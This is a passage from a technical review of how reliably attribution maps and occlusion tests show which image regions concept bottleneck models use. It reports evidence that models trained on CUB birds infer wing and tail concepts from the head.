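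LRP has a similar problem. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps for VGG-16 still show the structure of a bird after several blocks of layers are randomized. Furby and colleagues used LRP on the same type of network, though perhaps with a different mix of rules. Their finding that relevance covered the whole bird is therefore weak evidence about what their networks had learned.

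Later work disputes how much the checks prove. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) traces some of the failures to the test images. Its experiments use pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Even guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients and had failed the original check, passed on these pictures. If a picture contains a single object, as most CUB photographs do, maps of a trained and an untrained network may both mark it because there is little else to mark.

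Passing doesn't prove much either. The textbook treats the check as a minimum that even the most naive method should meet, and a map of random specks computed from the weights would meet it. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer designed to show each patch's contribution. Its maps change greatly when its weights become random, so they depend on what the network learned, but they could still mark the wrong parts of the image as evidence.

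### Evidence that moves before the map is drawn

Most measurements on birds since 2024 have used Grad-CAM or a closely related method. Grad-CAM correctly shows how much positive evidence each cell added when the concept score is a plain average over the cells, as in the network that *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* describes.

The error can come in the next step, when software enlarges the grid and lays it over the photograph. If the photograph is 224 pixels wide and the grid is 7 by 7, each cell sits over a square 32 pixels wide. By the receptive-field formula given earlier, one 3-by-3 layer at this resolution widens the receptive field by 64 pixels, and two layers widen it by 128, more than half the width of the photograph. Two such layers can carry a strong response to a dark eye into a cell two rows further down, over the wing. If that cell then adds 6 to the sum, Grad-CAM correctly assigns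 6 to that cell, and the enlarged map highlights the wing. But all of the evidence came from the eye, so covering the wing would change nothing. Evidence from the wing can appear over the head in the same way.

How far evidence moves in practice depends on the network. A cell has more routes from the pixels beneath it than from those at the edge of its receptive field. Along one dimension, two layers of width 3 give three routes from the central position and one from each outermost position. If the weights were similar, a cell would therefore depend mostly on the pixels beneath it. But training on concept labels doesn't keep the weights similar, and it strengthens any route that helps predict the label.

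Saralajew and colleagues avoided the problem by using BagNet, in which each cell draws on only one small patch of the image. They still found that the network used the head in place of other parts of the bird, so the mismatch is not just an artifact of the maps, at least in that network. Ordinary networks can combine evidence from the whole bird and may behave differently.

### Chance-level scores on transformers

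In a transformer, evidence can move across the whole image in a single layer, and there is also no single obvious grid for Grad-CAM to use. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places within each transformer block that Grad-CAM could take its values from. Some come before the step that mixes the patches and some after, which changes what the map means. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or something close to it to transformers, and most didn't fully specify how they had adapted it.

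This makes it hard to interpret the near-chance transformer scores of Huang and colleagues, who used Grad-CAM++. Their four kinds of CBM got clearly different scores with convolutional networks but similar scores with transformers. It would be odd for the kind of CBM to matter so much in one type of network and hardly at all in the other, so the maps more likely failed to show which image regions the transformers used.

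Models built on transformers can still score well, though. The one in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* had higher trustworthiness scores than twelve earlier models after it was trained on marked regions. But such training can change which cells the network stores its evidence in, so it doesn't show where the maps went wrong in models trained without marked regions. Those models' near-chance scores are best treated as almost no evidence about whether they used the named parts.

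### The same head on every map

Even a map that marks the right regions doesn't show what the network recognised there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted body. The LRP map for the species is strongest on the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of these features mattered, or how much they counted compared with the feathers. Achtibat and colleagues add that maps for birds almost always mark the head or upper body, whatever the species.

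The researchers' own method, Concept Relevance Propagation, splits the map by channel. It runs LRP backwards from the output, but at a chosen layer it lets relevance through only one channel before continuing to the pixels. This gives a separate map and a total relevance for each channel. To find out what a channel responds to, the researchers look at the photographs in which it was most relevant to a prediction, then name it by eye. For the flicker, they found channels for "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head and two for "dots" on the body. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature.

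That need not contradict the ordinary map, because a large area of weak relevance can add up to more than a small area of strong relevance. If 100 pixels on the head have a relevance of 3 each and 1,000 pixels on the body have 0.5 each, the head's total is 300 and the body's is 500, but the brightest spot is on the head, so a score based on the peak would record only the head.

The same limit affects Furby and colleagues' inference from similar maps for a crown colour and a wing shape that the network probably used the same image features for both. That may be true, but two maps can also look alike when one concept depends on the colour of the head and the other on its markings. Separating the channels could distinguish these cases, but the method would still have LRP's weaknesses, and the channel names are the researchers' interpretation.

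### What attribution cannot guarantee

Better methods might fix some of these failures, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies to all methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Integrated Gradients was designed to have completeness. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then an input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

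An Integrated Gradients attribution alone doesn't show whether a function responds to a small change in its input. The one-input function used earlier to introduce the method has an attribution of 1 at $x=2$, although a small change in $x$ there has no effect on its output. The function $G(x)=x/2$ has the same attribution at $x=2$, but its output changes whenever $x$ does. The function $H(x)=x(x-2)$ has an attribution of zero at $x=2$ because it is 0 at both $x=0$ and $x=2$, even though its slope at $x=2$ is 2.

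The theorem extends this to any model class about as flexible as a neural network. One can alter such a model far from the photograph until an input has any attribution one likes, while its behaviour near the photograph stays the same. Suppose a user tries to decide from the attribution whether the output responds to a feature. Let the sensitivity be the worst-case probability of recognising that it does, and the specificity the worst-case probability of recognising that it doesn't. Then

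$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

Attribution methods might work better on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and tested whether the attributions had predicted the effect. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better than Integrated Gradients and SHAP. On images, all five methods did about as well as guessing.

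In the examples above, Integrated Gradients correctly divides up the difference in the network's output between the photograph and a baseline, and a defender could say it was never meant to predict the effect of small changes. But someone who asks whether a network used the leg wants to know how the output would change if only the leg were different, and a comparison with an entirely black image doesn't show that. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which discards negative values and so produces attributions that don't add up in the required way, but this doesn't guarantee that Grad-CAM's maps are reliable.

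*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two networks are equally accurate, but one relies more on the head and the other more on the wing. A faithful ranking puts the head first for one network and the wing first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete one must place one part above the other. Such pairs of networks are easy to imagine in CUB, where a species' head and wing labels always occur together. The result allows a correct map of one network, but that map may not hold for another network trained on the same photographs.

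Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the network many times on altered inputs. For leg colour, that means recolouring or hiding the leg in the photograph and checking whether the concept score changes.

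## Does the model's answer change when the part is hidden?

An *occlusion test* hides a region of the photograph, runs the network again and compares the new concept score with the old one. It doesn't need an attribution map. If a network predicts "wing colour: black" from the wing, hiding the wing should lower the score.

Covering any region of a photograph might lower the score by disturbing the network, so a careful test also hides a random region and an unrelated body part. Suppose the score for a black wing is 0.90 on the full photograph, 0.30 with the wing hidden, 0.85 with a random patch hidden and 0.35 with the head hidden. Covering a random patch lowers the score by only about 0.05. But hiding the head lowers it by 0.55, almost as much as the 0.60 for the wing, so the score depends heavily on both. A researcher who hid only the wing would miss the dependence on the head and wrongly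 conclude that the score was based mainly on the wing.

### Birds without bills

The earliest tests on CUB used single photographs and no control masks. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher trained Inception-v3 on the usual 112 concepts. They then edited out a bird's bill in one version of a photograph and its whole head in another, and checked the scores for a black bill, a bill shorter than the head and an "all-purpose" bill shape. All three scores stayed high without the bill. Without the head, two stayed high and the third fell, so the third had apparently depended on something on the head other than the bill.

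Heidemann and colleagues considered such hand-made edits suitable only for a first, qualitative look. They also tried them on traffic signs, with a network that predicts whether the digits 1 and 2, which often occur together, are present. Erasing the 1 barely changed either score, while erasing the 2 changed both, so the network seemed to be using the 2 as a proxy for the 1. The effect of erasing the 2 varied a lot between training runs, and they suspected that some of the networks used neither digit.

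In one example from Huang and colleagues, a standard CBM predicted "forehead: grey" with a probability of 86.4 per cent, but the Grad-CAM map highlighted the bird's underparts. With the head removed, the probability was still 82.7 per cent. Both results suggest that the forehead mattered little here, but one photograph isn't enough to tell how common this is.

### Measuring locality

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) defined the idea in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* The *local region* of a concept, $\mathcal L_j(x)$, is the smallest set of pixels in photograph $x$ that is enough to determine concept $j$. A model respects locality if changes outside this region do not affect the concept score $g_j(x)$. They measured this in three ways, each changing the picture differently.

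*Locality leakage* uses the worst possible change. An optimiser alters the pixels outside the local region, however unnaturally, to move the score as far as it can:

$$\max_{x'}\ |g_j(x')-g_j(x)|\quad\text{where } x'=x \text{ inside } \mathcal L_j(x)$$

Despite the name, this differs from leakage of species information through concept scores. Raman and colleagues measured it on artificial pictures of squares and triangles, in which the shape at one location gives no information about the shape at another. Every network predicted the shapes perfectly, yet the optimiser moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. The scores moved more in deeper networks even when the receptive field stayed the same size. The measure is very strict, though, because a network can be vulnerable to pixel patterns that never occur in photographs and still use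 the right region in ordinary photographs.

*Locality intervention* uses only real pictures. It replaces the photograph with another with the same value for the concept and records the largest disagreement between the two scores. On CUB, this disagreement was about 0.14 when the training data contained half of the available combinations of concepts. But the second photograph shows a different bird, so the named part changes along with everything else. A mistake on one photograph also counts as a disagreement, so this measure is weak evidence of which region the network used.

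*Locality masking* is an occlusion test. It compares the average change in a concept score when a mask covers the concept's own part with the change when a mask covers the part of an unrelated concept:

$$|g_j(x_{\text{own part hidden}})-g_j(x)|\quad\text{and}\quad|g_j(x_{\text{other part hidden}})-g_j(x)|$$

Raman and colleagues blacked out everything in CUB images within 0.3 image widths of the part's position, except pixels closer to another part. In a standard CBM, hiding the named part changed the score by 0.113, and hiding other parts changed it by 0.107. For a label-free CBM, the changes were 0.053 and 0.052.

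The size of these changes is hard to judge because the metric as defined averages over all concepts, including the many that are absent and already score near zero. If 24 of the 112 concepts were present, as the model predicted for the Baltimore oriole, and all their scores fell from 1 to 0, the average change would be only 0.21, so a change of 0.113 is not negligible. The changes hardly depended on which part the mask covered, which is more revealing than their size. Hiding the belly, for example, changed the scores for the back by about 0.10, roughly as much as it changed those for the belly itself.

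Raman and colleagues also varied the size of the mask over the tail, for tail concepts that the network had predicted with at least 75 per cent confidence. Larger masks changed the scores more, but even a mask with a radius of 0.3 image widths didn't make the predictions seriously uncertain. The researchers suggest that the network infers the colour of the tail from the chest, which it may have learned to do because some training photographs don't show the tail.

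The standard CBM was more selective on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with objects such as bowls and spoons. Hiding the object changed its score by 0.144, compared with 0.095 for other objects.

Jeon and colleagues tested label-free concept bottleneck models (CBMs) by blacking out the named part's bounding box, for concepts that GPT-4o judged to be present. On CUB, LfCBM kept 87.2 per cent of its score and VLG-CBM kept 90.4 per cent. The average losses were 0.110 and 0.086, so a typical LfCBM score fell from about 0.86 to 0.75. On photographs of other animals, the models kept more of their scores, 93.6 and 98.7 per cent. They describe no control masks, so it is unclear how much of these small losses came from hiding the part and how much from adding a black rectangle.

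### Concept embedding models

A standard CBM gives its species layer one number per concept, which costs accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something that distinguishes the species. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, designed an alternative that gives the species layer a vector for each concept. From the photograph, a *concept embedding model* (CEM) computes two vectors for concept $i$: $\hat c_i^{+}$, meant for when the concept is present, and $\hat c_i^{-}$, for when it is absent. A scoring function turns the pair into a probability $\hat p_i$, which then mixes them:

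$$\hat c_i=\hat p_i\,\hat c_i^{+}+(1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^{-}$$

The species layer receives one mixed vector for each concept. The user sees only the probabilities and intervenes by setting one of them to 1 or 0, which selects one of that concept's two vectors. In the version that Saralajew and colleagues tested, each vector has 16 numbers, so the species layer receives 1,792 numbers for the 112 concepts.

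A CEM can therefore change its species prediction without changing the concept probabilities. Suppose $\hat p_i$ stays at 0.9 and $\hat c_i^{-}$ at (0, 0), while $\hat c_i^{+}$ changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The mixed vector then changes from (1.8, 0) to (0, 1.8), which may change the predicted species, but the user still sees a probability of 0.9.

In Raman and colleagues' masking test on CUB, a CEM's scores changed by 0.035 when the mask covered the named part and by 0.034 when it covered other parts. For ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, the changes were 0.008 and 0.007. The standard CBM's scores changed by 11.3 points. These figures are changes in the scores, although Saralajew and colleagues cite the results as changes in concept accuracy of at most 3.5 points.

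Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs as a partial remedy, arguing that their richer representation of each concept helps them tell concepts apart. The CUB figures don't support this. Both models' scores barely changed whichever part was hidden, and the gap between hiding the named part and hiding other parts was 0.001 for each, compared with 0.006 for the standard CBM.

### The audit of October 2026

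Saralajew and colleagues used both kinds of control to compare a CEM with a model built on BagNet, in which each cell covers a patch 33 pixels wide. This local model compares every patch with a learned vector for the concept and uses the best match as the concept score. Both models learned from class-level labels. For each concept present in a photograph, the researchers blurred the named part and measured how far the score fell, then did the same with random regions and unrelated parts.

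They published the fall for the named part and its difference from each control. Subtracting gives the falls for the controls themselves:

| Average fall in concept score | Local model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Named part blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Random region blurred | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Unrelated part blurred | 0.284 | 0.031 |

The two columns use different scales. The local model's scores are similarities between −1 and 1, and the CEM's are probabilities between 0 and 1. The underlying networks, the cropping of the photographs and the image–concept pairs tested also differ. So 0.437 against 0.034 doesn't mean the local model is thirteen times as sensitive to the named part.

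Comparisons within a column are safer. In the local model, blurring the named part lowered the score about five times as much as blurring a random region and 1.5 times as much as blurring an unrelated part. In the CEM, blurring the named part lowered the score twice as much as blurring a random region, but only 1.1 times as much as blurring an unrelated part. The CEM's scores fell slightly when a part of the bird was blurred, and it made little difference which part it was.

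A small fall in probability can also reflect a large loss of evidence if the model was nearly certain to begin with. A fall of 0.034 from a probability of 0.5 means a drop of only 0.14 in the raw score, but the same fall from 0.993 means a drop of about 1.8. The CEM may therefore have lost more evidence than its probabilities suggest. That wouldn't explain why hiding the named part had nearly the same effect as hiding unrelated parts, since the probability scale compresses both effects.

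Blurring the named part changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4 per cent of cases. A user could then see a different species name above an almost identical list of concepts. This change probably comes through the vectors, because the CEM uses information that the concept scores don't contain. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the scores alone, it identified 69.7 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 76.9 per cent for the CEM.

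The local model's average combines large effects for parts on the head with much smaller effects for other parts. Blurring a part on the head lowered the score by 0.755 and changed the predicted species in 49.4 per cent of cases. Blurring other parts lowered the score by only 0.135 and changed the prediction in 13.9 per cent of cases. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the model often uses the head as a proxy for the rest of the body.

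The figure may also be low because a blur around a wing's keypoint can leave some of the wing visible, and one clear patch can keep the score up in a model that uses the best match. Blurring the head and looking only at the wing scores would be a more direct test, but these averages don't separate those scores out. The local model's scores mostly peak on the head, though, so the likelier explanation is that it uses the head as a proxy.

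### A bird with a hole in it

The main objection to occlusion tests is that a bird with a black patch over its wing is unlike anything in the training photographs, so the network's response may reveal little about how it treats normal birds. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be. A network that classified 76.68 per cent of normal ImageNet pictures correctly fell to 0.5 per cent when a random 90 per cent of the pixels were replaced with a constant colour. But a network trained from scratch on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53 per cent. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the first network failed largely because they were unlike the pictures it was trained on.

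The objection that a masked picture may disturb a network because it looks strange is more serious when a score falls than when it stays the same, since we would expect a disturbance to change the score. For bird concepts, the score usually barely changes. But a mask can also keep a score up by supplying false evidence. For example, a black mask over a black wing leaves something black where the wing was. Raman and colleagues therefore repeated their CUB test with masks in the average colour of the training photographs, and again it made little difference whether the mask covered the named part or another one.

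Blurring avoids hard edges and looks more like an ordinary photograph, but it can leave the relevant information visible. A blurred black wing is still black, so a score for wing colour might barely change even if it depends entirely on the wing. This weakens the CEM result, particularly for colours. The same kind of blur lowered the local model's scores for parts of the head by 0.755, so it removed information those scores depended on, but a CEM's scores might be less sensitive to blur.

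Hiding a part makes the image look unusual, which can itself change the model's answer. Control masks partly address this problem, because hiding a random patch also makes the image unusual. They work best when they are similar to the main mask in size and position, since blurring a patch of sky may disturb a network less than blurring a patch of bird. Hiding an unrelated part of the bird is therefore a more informative control than hiding a random region.

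Raman and colleagues' artificial pictures provide a check on the masking test. Hiding the named shape changed a standard CBM's score by 0.500, and hiding another shape changed it by only 0.052, so the test can detect a network that uses the right region. For a CEM, the changes were 0.380 and 0.355. The other shapes gave no information about the named one, so the CEM can't have been relying on a useful proxy. Either the black patches disturbed it or it had learned chance patterns from a small training set. Similar changes for named and unrelated parts therefore don't always point to a proxy. These figures need some caution because their table's caption describes the masking test as omitted for the artificial pictures.

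Retraining answers the objection most thoroughly. Hooker and colleagues' ROAR ("remove and retrain") method ranks the pixels of every picture with an attribution method and replaces the top-ranked ones with the average colour, in both the training and the test pictures. It then trains five networks from scratch and measures how much accuracy has fallen. The altered test pictures now resemble the pictures these networks were trained on.

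But the retrained networks are new networks, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that retraining reveals more about the dataset than about any particular model, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the accuracy a retrained network can reach depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered pictures. If researchers hid every bill in CUB and trained a new CBM, it could probably still predict bill shape by recognising the species. That would show that a proxy is available, but not whether the original CBM used it.

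*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called Eval-X, which trains a network on images with randomly hidden pixels so that incomplete images are normal inputs. Eval-X also replaces the network under investigation with another. Alshami and colleagues leave masking out of their benchmark because it can introduce artefacts. They instead use tests such as synthetic birds with one attribute swapped.

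### When two regions carry the same information

Even if the mask causes no artefacts, an unchanged score doesn't prove that the network makes no use of the hidden part. Suppose a network uses both the wing and the head to predict whether a bird has a black wing. Each part adds 4 to a raw score that starts at −2, so with both visible the raw score is 6 and the probability is 0.998. Hiding the wing removes half of the evidence, but the raw score is still 2 and the probability falls only to 0.88. Hiding the head instead has the same effect, and hiding both lowers the probability to 0.12.

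When a model keeps only the best match, hiding the part it used may change the score very little. If the best patch on the wing scores 0.80 and the best on the head scores 0.78, the model uses the wing's score. Hiding the wing lowers the score by only 0.02, because the best match is then on the head.

If hiding a part leaves the score unchanged, the part wasn't necessary for the prediction on that photograph, given everything else in view. The network may still use the part. But if the score for a bill shape stays high when the bird's head is hidden, a user can't rely on a high score to mean that the network has detected a bill of that shape.

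Hooker and colleagues point out that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is gone, and recommend removing more and more of the picture to find where it drops. Heidemann and colleagues' edits work a little like this, since one bill concept persisted when the bill was removed but not when the whole head was. Another option is to hide everything except the named part. In the example with two sources of evidence, the wing alone would still give a probability of 0.88, whereas a network that used only the head would lose its evidence. However, this test hides much more of the photograph, which makes the problem of unfamiliar pictures worse.

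## Why would a head or an eye stand in for a wing or a tail?

Class-level labels give every photograph of a species the same wing and tail labels. A network that recognises the species from the head can therefore predict all of these labels correctly, so the training error doesn't penalise it for ignoring the wing and tail.

### What class-level labels reward

Training compares the probability $p$ that a network outputs for a concept with a label of 1 or 0. The usual error is $-\log p$ if the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is 0. Suppose that, among all the photographs that look alike to the network, a fraction $q$ have the label 1. The average error on them is

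$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p=q$. The ideal concept score is therefore the probability that the label is 1, given whatever the network can see.

With class-level labels, the species alone determines the label. Let $c(k,y)$ be the label of concept $k$ for species $y$, and $P(y\mid x)$ the probability that photograph $x$ shows species $y$. The ideal score is then

$$P(\text{concept } k\mid x)=\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,c(k,y)$$

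The photograph affects this sum only through the species probabilities, so any region that identifies the species is enough.

Suppose a photograph shows only a bird's head, and the head makes it 90 per cent likely that the bird belongs to a species labelled "black tail". The ideal score for "black tail" is then 0.9, even with no tail in view. A network that output 0.5 because no tail was visible would have an average error of 0.69 on such photographs, compared with 0.33 for one that output 0.9, so training favours the higher score.

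The network can score the tail correctly from the head without narrowing the bird down to one species. If the head could belong to any of five gull species, and all five are labeled "white tail", the ideal score for "white tail" is 1.

An older method, Indirect Attribute Prediction, uses this sum deliberately. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) compares it with other ways of recognising classes that have no training pictures. The method trains an ordinary classifier and multiplies its class probabilities by a table of class attributes. A CBM is supposed to work in the other direction, from attributes to species, but its concept error doesn't prevent the image network from learning the same calculation internally. Well before CBMs, Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014) warned in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share* that existing methods tended to learn properties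 that merely correlate with the intended attribute.

The shortcut fails for two species that differ only in the tail. Judging by the head, each is 50 per cent likely, so the best score for "black tail" without seeing the tail is 0.5, with an average error of 0.69. Using the tail can reduce this error almost to zero, so training rewards it. The reward is small when the head is already a good guide to the species. If the head makes one species 99 per cent likely, the average error is only 0.06, and using the tail can't reduce it by more than that. Even for the two species that differ only in the tail, the head is enough to predict every concept they share, such as wing colour.

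### Why the head in particular

The derivation explains why another part can replace the tail, but it doesn't distinguish among the parts that identify the species. In *Fine-grained visual recognition with salient feature detection*, Feng, Wang and Ge (2018) trained separate networks on CUB, each on crops of a single part, to find out how well each part identifies the species.

| Image shown to the network | Species identified correctly (%) |
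|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 78.9 |
| Head | 77.0 |
| Wing | 53.2 |
| Breast | 48.6 |
| Leg | 31.7 |
| Tail | 29.5 |

Using the head alone was almost as accurate as using the whole photograph. When Feng and colleagues added the head crop to a system that used the whole photograph and a crop of the bird, accuracy rose from 83.4 to 87.9 per cent. Then adding the wing, breast, leg and tail raised it only to 88.1 per cent.

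Identifying the species of 77 per cent of birds correctly would be enough to match the concept accuracy of real CBMs. Wrong guesses are usually similar species, which share many labels with the correct one. If a wrong guess still gets 80 per cent of the concepts right, overall concept accuracy is 0.77 × 100 + 0.23 × 80 = 95.4 per cent.

The comparison somewhat favours the head, because the head crop covers seven of CUB's 15 keypoints, including the beak and throat, and every crop was enlarged to the same size. The software that located parts in the test photographs also found the head correctly 88 per cent of the time but the leg only 59 per cent, so some of the "leg" crops showed something else. With different crops, *Iterative Object and Part Transfer for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2017) found the body more informative than the head, at 74.0 per cent against 67.4, so the head's advantage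 is over other single parts and not over the rest of the bird together.

The head may also be useful to a classifier because it has a lot of detail in a small area. A patch 33 pixels wide can contain an eye, the base of the bill and several markings, while a wing patch of the same size may be plain brown. This would matter most for networks such as BagNet, which limit every cell to a small patch.

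### What the labels can support

If networks predict concepts from the species, they should agree with the class-level labels better than a careful observer of each photograph would. Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB's image-level labels match the class-level ones for only about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers rated "definite" leaves about 55 per cent of the pairs and raises agreement to just 84 per cent, so hesitant answers aren't the main cause of the mismatch.

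A network that predicted exactly what the workers saw would have a concept accuracy of about 82 per cent, but five of the six models that Alshami and colleagues tested on CUB reached 95 or 96 per cent. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can only score so far above 82 per cent by predicting features typical of the species, whether or not they are visible.

The conclusion is probably right, but 82 per cent is not a firm upper limit, because the workers made mistakes. Koh and colleagues took the majority vote to remove such mistakes. Suppose each answer had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and the class-level label matched what was visible 90 per cent of the time. The measured agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but a perfect observer would agree with the labels 90 per cent of the time.

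Hidden parts also explain only a minority of the disagreements. In about 65 per cent of them, the worker ticked a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. When a tail is hidden, the label marks it as present and the worker leaves it unticked. So at most about 6 per cent of all pairs can involve a label for something the worker couldn't see. Some of the other disagreements come from differences between males and females. Word choice could account for more. If 40 per cent of workers call a species' belly red and 40 per cent call it rufous, neither colour gets a majority, and the species gets neither label.

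Still, participants can't check concepts that describe hidden body parts, so *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used only photographs in which all the relevant body regions were clearly visible for its user study.

Comparing trained networks avoids some of the uncertainty about the workers. Saralajew and colleagues trained the same CBM design on each kind of label and tested both versions against the class-level labels. The version trained on image-level labels got 84.1 per cent right, and the one trained on class-level labels got 94.6 per cent. The difference of about ten points is a better estimate of what class-level training adds. Much of it is presumably knowledge of the species, because the class-level labels differ from the image-level ones in being decided by a vote within each species.

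### How many species the true concepts can identify

Saralajew and colleagues also tested the reverse, how well the concepts identify the species. They gave classifiers the image-level labels of the 112 concepts and no photograph. The best of the three classifiers (a linear model, a small neural network and a set of decision trees) identified the species of 37.5 per cent of the birds. They left out the class-level labels because each species has its own fixed list, which a classifier could look up.

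By contrast, a linear classifier given only a standard CBM's concept scores identified 69.0 per cent of the birds. Even when the CBM had learned from image-level labels, the classifier identified 57.2 per cent. The scores therefore carry more information about the species than the labels they were meant to reproduce.

Not all of this extra information has to come from proxies. A network may identify a colour more accurately than a hurried worker, and a score of 0.7 can represent a shade that a yes-or-no label can't. When Saralajew and colleagues took the CBM trained on image-level labels and rounded its scores to yes or no, the share of birds identified fell from 57.2 to 52.1 per cent. They therefore treat 37.5 per cent as the middle of a range, not a limit.

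### A synthetic bird with one feature changed

The formula also implies that changing one feature of an otherwise typical bird should hardly change the species probabilities, and that the network should keep predicting the species' usual concepts. Edited pictures can test this. Alshami and colleagues showed six CUB-trained models synthetic birds with one attribute replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34 per cent of the time, which is below chance, and recognised that the old one was gone 50 to 61 per cent of the time.

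Alshami and colleagues think the results are consistent with models that have memorised a list of concepts for each species. The second figure suggests that memorisation doesn't fully explain them, since a model that only recalled such a list would rarely detect that an attribute was missing. But the altered birds may have looked less like their species, which would lower the scores of all its usual concepts, or the networks may have responded poorly to synthetic pictures.

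### Four ways in for species information

Saralajew and colleagues then asked which design choices cause concept scores to carry information about the species. They varied one network design, trained each version on class-level labels and measured how many species a linear classifier could identify from the final concept scores alone. Each concept score is the best match between a learned concept vector and the feature vectors of the grid's cells, as in the local model from their occlusion test.

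The researchers compared ResNet50, a standard network whose receptive field covers most or all of the image, with BagNets, each limited to one of three patch sizes. Each concept had its own feature vectors in all but two versions, where all the concepts shared them. One version was also trained on the error in predicting the species.

| Network | Feature vectors | Training | Concept accuracy (%) | Species identified from scores (%) |
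|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2 | 20.6 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Joint | 70.6 | 55.0 |

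The size of the receptive field made the largest difference. Going from ResNet50 to 33-pixel patches cut the share of species identified from 72 to 43 per cent, while concept accuracy fell by only about five points. Most of the lost information therefore seems to have helped identify the species but did little to identify the concepts. Results for smaller patches are harder to interpret, because a patch 9 pixels wide is also too small to show the shape of a bill or the pattern of a wing. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that replacing ResNet50 with a BagNet may change more than the receptive field.

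They note that 43 per cent is close to the 37.5 per cent that the true image-level concepts support. But similar totals don't show that the information comes from the same places, because the 33-pixel model can reach 43 per cent by recognising heads.

In these models, sharing feature vectors reduced both concept accuracy and the number of species identified. This is because the models score each concept by the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the concept vector, so a shared vector can match two concepts well only if their concept vectors point in nearly the same direction. If a patch shows a wing that is both black and striped, a closer match to one concept can mean a weaker match to the other. The result is therefore weak evidence about sharing in an ordinary CBM, which doesn't use cosines.

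An ordinary CBM multiplies the cosine by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$s_k=\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

Here $g(x)$ is the feature vector, $w_k$ is the weight vector for concept $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. If $w_k$ has length 1 and the cosine is 0.2, a feature vector of length 10 gives a score of 2 and one of length 20 gives a score of 4. Lengthening the feature vector therefore raises every positive concept score without making the vector match any concept better. In a separate experiment with a standard CBM, Saralajew and colleagues found a correlation of 0.575 between the length of the feature vector and the number of concepts with extreme scores.

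When they fixed both lengths at 1, species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 per cent, while concept accuracy barely changed. They conclude that the length carries information about the species. But fixing the lengths also confines the raw scores to between −1 and 1, which the sigmoid turns into probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73. The species layer may have been hard to train on such a narrow range. The CBM in this experiment was also much less accurate than usual, even before the change, so this is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence.

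Joint training gives a clearer result because the network stayed the same. Adding the species error raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 per cent and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent. If about a fifth of the concepts are present in a typical bird, always answering "absent" would score higher, at about 80 per cent. The species error had made the concept scores more useful for naming the bird but less useful for describing it. The shortcut doesn't require joint training, though, since the 72 per cent for ResNet50 came from training on concepts alone.

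### Where the local scores peak

Another advantage of the 33-pixel BagNet is that each concept score comes from one known patch. Saralajew and colleagues trained one version on class-level labels and another on image-level labels. They then measured how often the best-matching patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the named part's keypoint, in images of 224 by 224 pixels. They counted only concepts that were present and correctly predicted, and whose part was visible.

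| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels (%) | Image-level labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

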